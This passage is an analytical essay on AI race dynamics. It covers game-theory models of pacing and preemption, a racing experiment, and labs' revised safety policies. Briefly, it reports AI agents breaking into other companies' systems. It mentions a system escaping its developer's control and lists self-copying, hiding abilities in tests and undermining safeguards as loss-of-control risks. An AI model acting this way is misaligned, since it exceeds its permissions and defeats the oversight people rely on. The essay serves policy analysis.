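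Developers also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys. A firm can then abandon pacing and race in secret for the whole delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead it never loses.

Firms do not pace when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they pace regardless of the delay when it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, they pace only if the delay is short enough. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, the formulas give a longest tolerable delay of about one year for a hazard of 0.06 and nearly six years for a hazard of 0.10. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the hazard is barely large enough to justify it.

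In the model, a system is harmless until it is deployed. A system that escaped its developer's control before release would cause a disaster sooner, so a secret sprint could be more dangerous than these figures suggest.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also begins with a disaster that hits everyone and arrives at nearly the opposite result. Two states are close to deploying general AI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the AI works as intended and is worth *V* to that state and nothing to the other. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them *D*. The expected payoffs are

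π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the state that deploys first, and

−(1 − π)*D* for the other.

Both lines contain the same disaster term, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of working, deployment costs 8 and a disaster causes a loss of 120. A state would rather go first than second once the AI is worth more than 10, but going first has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 40. The paper calls the range between 10 and 40 the "suicide region", where a state rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. If a disaster causes a loss of 1,200 instead, the region stretches from 10 to 310, so a worse disaster doesn't delay deployment at all, and the states accept far worse bets.

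The danger can even speed up the race. If a state believes its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's has only 70 percent, going first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. With *D* at 120, that reduction is worth 12, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if the AI had no other value. The paper calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes such reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Among people who trust themselves more than their competitors, those who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest motive to hurry.

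All of this assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not, in which case waiting protects nobody. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire survives as long as its rival also holds fire. The paper compares deploying first with deploying second but leaves out the case in which neither deploys.

The result changes when we include the case in which neither state deploys, which is worth 0 to both. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits if the state waits. With the AI worth 20 and a disaster worth −120, deploying first is worth −16 and waiting is worth −24(1 − *p*), so waiting is better if *p* is above one third. If a disaster is worth −1,200, deploying first is worth −232 and waiting is worth −240(1 − *p*), so a 4 percent chance that the rival will wait is enough. The size of the disaster matters again, and a larger one now favors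 restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh's model differs from the suicide-region model in whether a competitor's restraint can lower the danger. In both models, a disaster ruins both sides equally. In Fudenberg and Koh's, that shared loss doesn't cancel out, because a leading firm that slows down makes a disaster less likely, and its rival may respond by slowing down too. The suicide-region model allows neither effect.

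*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* defends its assumption by comparing its model with one from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the RAND model, presented in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. According to *Strategic Preemption*, safe development becomes stable in that model once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Strategic Preemption* replies that once a race is under way, each side has to expect the other to accelerate. This describes the final days before deployment well, if no message or inspection could still stop the other side, but it is less convincing for the years before, when neither competitor has finished and both can still change speed.

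### A moratorium in each state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look for conditions under which a state would keep to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Critics often say that a moratorium would be good for everyone but that no state would keep to it. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no such risk if it wins. They measure the harm from losing control, *C*, relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a *C* of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

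Take a contest in which the winner gets everything and a small lead in capability matters a great deal. Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. For these settings, the formulas reduce to two thresholds. A state pauses in response to a pausing rival if *C* is above 5.2*P* − 1, and it pauses even if the rival races if *C* is above 19.7*P* − 1. Applying both thresholds to both states gives these outcomes:

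| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states follow the same pattern as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They race when the danger is small and pause when it is very large, and in between the outcome depends on trust. The pattern changes when one state is clearly ahead. A frontrunner with an 88 percent chance of winning can accept the risk of pausing, but the laggard may see that pause as its only chance to catch up.

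The table partly supports both sides of a dispute about close races. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest over powerful military technology is, because both powers then get the technology at about the same time and the balance between them survives. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint is greatest when states are nearly level. In the table, equal states that trust each other can sustain a pause when the cost of disaster, *C*, is 1.6, while unequal states need 2.8 or 3.6. Without trust, equal states need a *C* of nearly 9.

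Both thresholds fall when there is less to win. For equal states, they drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser of a safe race still gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit. They also fall, to 0.8 and 2.2, if uncertainty about the technology doubles, because a state that sprints is then less sure of winning.

The model may overstate the appeal of a moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, with no risk. A ban under which nobody built it would give the states less. If such a ban were worth zero to both, a state facing a pausing rival would prefer to race until *C* passed 5.7 rather than 1.6, since only then would 15 percent of *C* outweigh an 85 percent chance of a safe result. A moratorium that works as a pause for safety research is therefore much easier to keep than an indefinite one.

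Whether governments expect that much harm is an empirical question. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments expect more harm than they used to, and cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in 2023. The letters and polls show that researchers and the public are worried, but not what governments think. Most of the government actions the paper cites date from 2023 and 2024, before the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 made winning the race official policy.

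Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But each country controls only its own conduct, and Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for one side only if it is confident enough that the other also faces limits. An essay published by Fortune (2026) describes the competition as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other does too. According to the essay, one benefit of cooperation is avoiding mistakes that hurt both countries, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

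### Why one laboratory's restraint achieves little

Confidence in a rival does not help if competitors cannot act on it. In Gan's model, the three laboratories each fix their pace in advance. Racing through the dangerous period takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6 percent risk under a common rule.

Gan explains this gap by asking how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) before a laboratory accepts it. Three laboratories that decide together accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, just enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A laboratory that decides alone requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much.

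The externality accounts for part of the difference, raising the required reduction to 0.0075. The rest comes from the contest for the commercial prize. In the model, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. Each month of delay reduces that advantage, so the laboratory requires a large gain in safety in return.

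The share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. On average, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 44 percent in a version where racing carries a 25 percent risk. Sharing the prize weakens the contest and liability for harm reduces the externality, so the case for sharing the prize grows stronger as the technology becomes more dangerous.

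If one laboratory adopts the common rule's pace alone, the other two cut the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, only 27 percent of the reduction when all three follow the rule. The other two are still competing with each other, and either can still cause a catastrophe. A promise by all three to keep to the slower pace would also fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

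That last result depends partly on Gan's assumption that laboratories cannot change their research share later. None of them can offer to slow down for as long as the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, which is how they sustain pacing without a regulator. Gan acknowledges that letting laboratories respond to each other's leads could change the outcome. A company may therefore achieve little by slowing down unconditionally, but could achieve more by making its restraint depend on what its rivals do.

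Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and outside audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits may push laboratories to do more safety work, but each laboratory remains just as eager to be first. Devoting 25 percent of computing power to safety still leaves a 54 percent risk, which a common rule on speed would cut to 4 percent. If audits make safety research more productive, laboratories respond by speeding up, which offsets some of the benefit. A productivity gain of a quarter would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 percent after the laboratories speed up.

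The model represents audits only through their effect on safety work. It leaves out an auditor with the power to hold back a dangerous system, and that power would itself limit speed.

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three laboratories come from a hypothetical example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. Gan fits the contest to that scenario, so the model is not evidence that real laboratories would race so hard. With a contest half as decisive, the racing risk is 49 percent. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, or carries a risk below about 12 percent, no contest, however decisive, produces the assumed behavior. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those figures are not for a race at full speed.

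The ranking of the policies is more reliable than the percentages, because it follows from who bears the danger and who gains from speed. A less drastic rule than the 69-month one can also help. The best common rule that delays arrival by no more than a year lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

### When transparency helps

In Armstrong's model, teams that know each other's capabilities run a greater risk than teams that know nothing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The results are compatible because information plays a different role in each model.

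In Armstrong's model, teams set their precautions once and cannot react afterwards, so news of a close rival only pushes the leader to choose weaker ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can change speed at any time. A firm that stops pacing gains only until its rival notices, so faster detection leaves less to gain. Although knowing a rival's position can provoke a sprint, knowing its conduct allows a firm to hold back for as long as the rival does.

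This only works if there is time to respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race. A state that can see that its rival is years from deployment has no need to rush and can judge its own system on its merits. Near the end, the same monitoring could cause a rush to deploy, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may launch an unsafe system first. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such final rush, since a firm that falls behind keeps earning profits. Which account fits AI depends on whether some system would give its owner a decisive and permanent advantage.

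The suggested remedy combines monitoring with a promise to share the AI's value. In the example with a disaster cost of 120, the state that comes second would need to receive about 43 percent of that value. The other state would then have no reason to deploy before the expected benefits to both states outweighed the expected harm to both. A government that believed it was about to win would find it hard to keep that promise.

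The most useful information for companies to reveal is how capable their unreleased models are and how fast those models are improving. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research group METR, could report this before deployment and shorten the delay that a cheater exploits. The White House Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. An audit that only the company and its auditor see may improve safety work, but it doesn't help competitors judge whether they can slow down without falling behind. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that, between states, outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

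Gan considers more radical openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each laboratory's research raises the danger of a single frontier that all of them share. This removes both the contest and the externality, so the laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some results, which would restore part of the contest. Publication would also give the findings to foreign competitors, whom Gan's model leaves out, and to people who want to misuse them. Reporting how far an AI model has advanced carries less of that risk than publishing how to build it.

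## Evidence that competition displaces safety work and long-run concerns

The models of racing and restraint show what competitors would do if they faced certain payoffs and calculated well, but real people and companies may behave differently. The argument that competition harms safety in practice combines three claims: that competitors take more risk than they would without a rival, that AI companies cut their safety effort because of competition, and that executives and officials stop thinking about remote catastrophes when they are trying to win.

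Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a company could keep its safety budget and still take more risk by releasing more powerful systems. A government could spend more on protecting AI systems from hackers while forgetting about the danger of losing control of those systems.

The claims also need different evidence. Supporting the first requires comparing people who face a rival with people who don't. Supporting the second requires figures showing that safety staff, computing power and testing time fall when a rival comes close. Supporting the third requires a record of what leaders discuss, fund and measure that separates remote dangers from immediate ones. Companies publish few of the figures needed for the second claim, so most of the evidence on it comes from policies, announcements and press reports.

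### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han tested this behavior directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analyzed the choices of 338 people, who played online in pairs as companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, a safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. If both players chose safe moves, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe moves, they earned 2 each. If only one chose an unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

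The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had moved unsafely in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people who liked gambles to behave differently from people who avoided them. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. Players in a third group, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose the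 unsafe move 64 percent of the time, but the researchers added that group after the first results had departed from their model. In addition, 69 percent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced.

The payoffs may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. If two players move safely for nine rounds, the expected length of a game, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. Even with a 90 percent maximum, one unsafe move in nine adds only a 10 percent risk, so the expected payoff is about 99 points. A little recklessness against a careful rival was therefore very profitable in every group. But if both players were always unsafe, the 90 percent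 maximum left them with less than 7 points each.

In a further exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players responded to each other. When a player had just moved safely and the race was about level, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. The effect is less than half as large in the statistical model they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as this smaller one about 6 percent of the time.

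The finding in the paper's title is more fragile. After a round in which both players had been safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe move. This result is barely statistically significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis excludes each player's opening move. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe.

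The experiment supports the idea that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another. It cannot show that competition makes people reckless in the first place, because every player had a rival and the same prize. Older experiments on contests come closer to showing this. Fernández Domingos and Han review several in which people took greater risks when risk-taking improved their relative standing, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the prize. They add that the effect varies with the rules of the contest and with how people did in earlier rounds.

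The experiment also put only the winner at risk: in a setback, the winner lost everything and the rival lost nothing. If a catastrophe hit both players, caution would be less rewarding because a reckless rival could still ruin a careful player, but both would gain more by holding back together. The experiment did not test which effect is stronger.

### Rivals in the companies' safety policies

OpenAI worried about racing long before it had close competitors. In its 2018 Charter, it expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). It also promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

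Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements for a dangerous capability if a competitor releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the competitor's.

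Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, although it does set a limit. OpenAI may lower its standards to match a rival's but not below them, and the policy says this is to avoid a race to the bottom. However, the least careful developer then decides how far everyone else may go. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival behaves worse, because once a system that helps people make biological weapons is freely available, a second one adds less danger. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the harsher conclusion stated in its title.

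Stronger evidence for the second claim would be an announcement that OpenAI had used the clause, which the policy obliges it to make.

Anthropic changed its safety policy because of what it expected rivals to do. Its 2023 policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, in effect from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

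The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting its models from theft by hostile states is now a recommendation to the industry. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

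Older versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contained an exception for rivals in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer about to reach one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

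An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

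Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors. The appendix does not promise a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the situation that worries people most about a race. In this respect the policy resembles the models. Armstrong's leader is careful when it is far enough ahead, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range hold back only while their rivals do.

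Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguard, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The revision is therefore good evidence that the prospect of competition can make a company withdraw a promise about the future, though it is not evidence that Anthropic had cut its current safety work.

Williams and Freund first disliked the revision but came to view it more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. The new policy requires regular reports on the overall risk of Anthropic's models. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

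### Shorter tests and delayed releases

The most direct sign of reduced effort comes from reports, noted by The Decoder in 2025, that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. The second claim predicts shorter reviews, but they have another possible explanation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company therefore built automated tests that keep up with the faster schedule, and kept slower expert investigations as a check. Automated tests take less time, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. However, pressure from competitors may partly explain the faster schedule.

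Testing less often can make the testing better, though it could look like a cut to an outsider. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

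Some companies have also accepted delays that a pure race would seem to rule out. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By October 2026, Anthropic had also built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, a published safety goal it had set for January 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

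Companies gave something up with these delays, which is evidence against the idea that no company can hold back under competition. The strength of that evidence depends on what they paused. Anthropic's pause applies to general release, and its chief executive still considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. A company that delays a product can keep improving its internal AI systems, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, those systems determine who is ahead.

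Competition can also raise standards, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic has hired many people who came because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, and he sees a similar effect with some customers. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but he also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and admits that a company is best able to raise others' standards when it is in the lead, and that competing from the lead speeds up the whole field.

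The spread of safety policies fits Amodei's account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Some developers also copied Anthropic's filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. But Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise of strong safeguards, and the companies that copied the promise may withdraw theirs too.

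Customers' demand for safety is a weaker incentive to prevent catastrophes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces give companies a reason, beyond the threat of lawsuits, to prevent accidents that harm their products' users, but too little incentive to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders.

### Is competition the cause?

A company may cut its safety effort for reasons other than competition. Trout lists several, including overconfident founders and too few assets to pay for the harm a disaster would do. A monopolist with either problem would also take too many risks. Companies also have less reason to fund safety research because other companies benefit from the results without paying for them.

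Anthropic's revision shows how these causes mix. Its announcement gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for industry-wide action. The political climate had turned against regulation. No company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and on this point Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Poor tests and unattainable security would be problems even for a company without rivals. The policy document puts more weight on competitors than the announcement does, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each reason counted.

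In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." The signatories know their workplaces well, but executives have a reason to blame their rivals, since a cut to safety work looks more excusable if competitors forced it.

A better study would compare releases by the same company. If the company tested models for fewer days when a rival was about to launch than when no launch was near, competition would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would need to know how many days the company tested each model, how much computing power it used for testing, and what its managers knew about the rival's plans. Companies keep most of this information private.

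The claim that competition displaces safety work is plausible but unproven. Competition has clearly shaped what companies promise, but the evidence that it has reduced their safety work is weaker, and some of their conduct in 2026 suggests the opposite.

### How remote dangers lose attention

A company can keep its safety staff and still neglect remote catastrophes if the staff spend their time on other things. Deadlines are one cause, because a study that takes a year can't influence a product that ships next month. Anthropic ran into this problem when assessing the risk from biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. To find out, it supported a long trial in a real laboratory. Anthropic reports that the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful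 models are available by the time such long studies end.

Anthropic is unusually open about this pressure. It publishes safety goals and grades itself on them because safety work can otherwise be hard to prioritize and, in the words of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Targets have a similar effect, because managers can act more easily on dangers they can measure. OpenAI's framework tracks a dangerous capability and requires safeguards against it only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself qualify. The framework lists several capabilities that could lead to a loss of human control only as subjects for further research. These include AI that copies itself, hides its abilities in tests or undermines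 safeguards. The rule is reasonable because a company can't enforce a threshold it can't measure, but it leaves the least understood dangers without required safeguards until somebody invents a test for them.

Elections push politicians to focus on the short term. Voters would quickly notice the costs of slowing AI. Roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios, so a slowdown could hurt many voters' savings before the next election. Voters may never notice the benefit of a precaution that works, because it prevents a disaster that might have happened long after the politician left office.

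The argument that a rival will win leads officials to ask whether they would rather have a system built at home or in China, instead of how dangerous it is. Sometimes this is the right question. A government that honestly compares the two dangers, like the American leaders who weighed a 10 percent risk against a 20 percent one, is still thinking about catastrophe. But if officials treat a rival's victory as the worst possible outcome without making that comparison, no warning about their own technology can change their minds.

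At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance openly argued that governments should focus on the opportunity AI offers. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, which had been the theme of the first summit in 2023. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, though he granted that some safety concerns remained.

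Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two cases differ, although many people took both new names as proof that the governments had lost interest in catastrophic risk. Britain's change took attention away from present social harms more than from remote ones. The British government said that its institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which suggests that it was still concerned about control of advanced AI.

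The American change fits the third claim better. The Commerce Department told the new center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The word "demonstrable" matters because nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over superintelligence in advance. Even here, competition was not the only cause. The administration that took office in January 2025 opposed many kinds of regulation, whether or not they affected the contest with China.

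Anthropic saw the same change in its dealings with government. In February 2026 it wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. Attention to safety began to return within months. In July, after several alarming incidents, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he had discussed with the White House the need to slow development. Competition with China was still under way, so rivalry alone does not determine how much attention leaders give to catastrophic risks.

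### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics worry instead that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. They also say this distraction suits technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

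Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

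Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with *p*-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

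| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

Only one of the six changes is a decrease, and it comes from the second experiment. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, so it deserves some weight, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

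The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can give every danger on a list a high rating, but a minister has limited time and a research council has a limited budget. Years of coverage might also have effects that five headlines do not. To find out whether concern about catastrophe crowds out other concerns in government, researchers would have to track staff, money and parliamentary time.

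The policy changes of 2025 give little support to the idea that attention to present harms and attention to extinction risk grew at each other's expense. When Britain's institute dropped its work on bias, the government was promoting economic growth and national security. OpenAI removed political persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in the same revision that listed self-copying AI only as a subject for research, although it kept other rules against using its products for political manipulation. People worried about either kind of harm may therefore have more to fear from rushed releases than from each other.

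## Reacting to harm or preparing for it

When developers hurry, they have less time to learn what a system can do before they release it. Governments then have to choose between making rules early, with little evidence, and making them after something has gone wrong. A government or company adopts a reactive policy after a harm or near miss, to prevent a similar one. An anticipatory policy sets up rules and institutions before the harm they are meant to prevent occurs.

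This distinction differs from the one between present and future harms, though people often confuse the two. A city that licenses delivery robots before the first one arrives is preparing for ordinary accidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, is reactive, although the worst dangers it addresses lie in the future. Sweezy (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down frontier models, and that lawmakers pushed for it days after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems.

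Whether a rule is national or global is also separate from whether it reacts to harm or anticipates it. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government kept silent for two days. Within five months, governments reacted by adopting a global rule, a convention that obliges states to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. American aviation has a national rule that anticipates harm. As Lawfare notes, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new airplane before it flies. Many of the agency's detailed requirements came out of crash investigations, but they also protect passengers on aircraft types that have never crashed. The case for making AI rules early therefore matters even to a government that acts alone, and making them global needs separate arguments.

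### The case for acting early

Societies learn to handle most technologies by making mistakes. Engineers study a collapsed bridge and build the next one differently. This works as long as enough people and institutions survive the mistake to correct it. Nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone, and people who permanently lost control of AI could no longer use what they had learned. This reason to prepare in advance applies only to such extreme cases. A wave of AI-assisted fraud would be painful, but governments could respond to it and most victims would recover.

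Building institutions also takes years. The first nuclear weapons exploded in 1945, the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the decades of diplomacy behind this system as a reason not to copy it for AI. But if AI does need some form of international control, the same history is a reason to start building it soon.

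*Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends preparing without first deciding what to prohibit. Its premise is that there is a real possibility AI will be as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what that AI could do. The essay therefore recommends that governments build the expertise and institutions to act in a broad range of scenarios.

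Control also gets harder as a technology spreads. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. AI models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are an extreme case. A company can decide not to publish the weights, but once thousands of people have copies, nobody can recall them.

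The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to change once it is established, so the dilemma doesn't settle the argument in favor of early rules. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later.

### When the danger outgrows the rule

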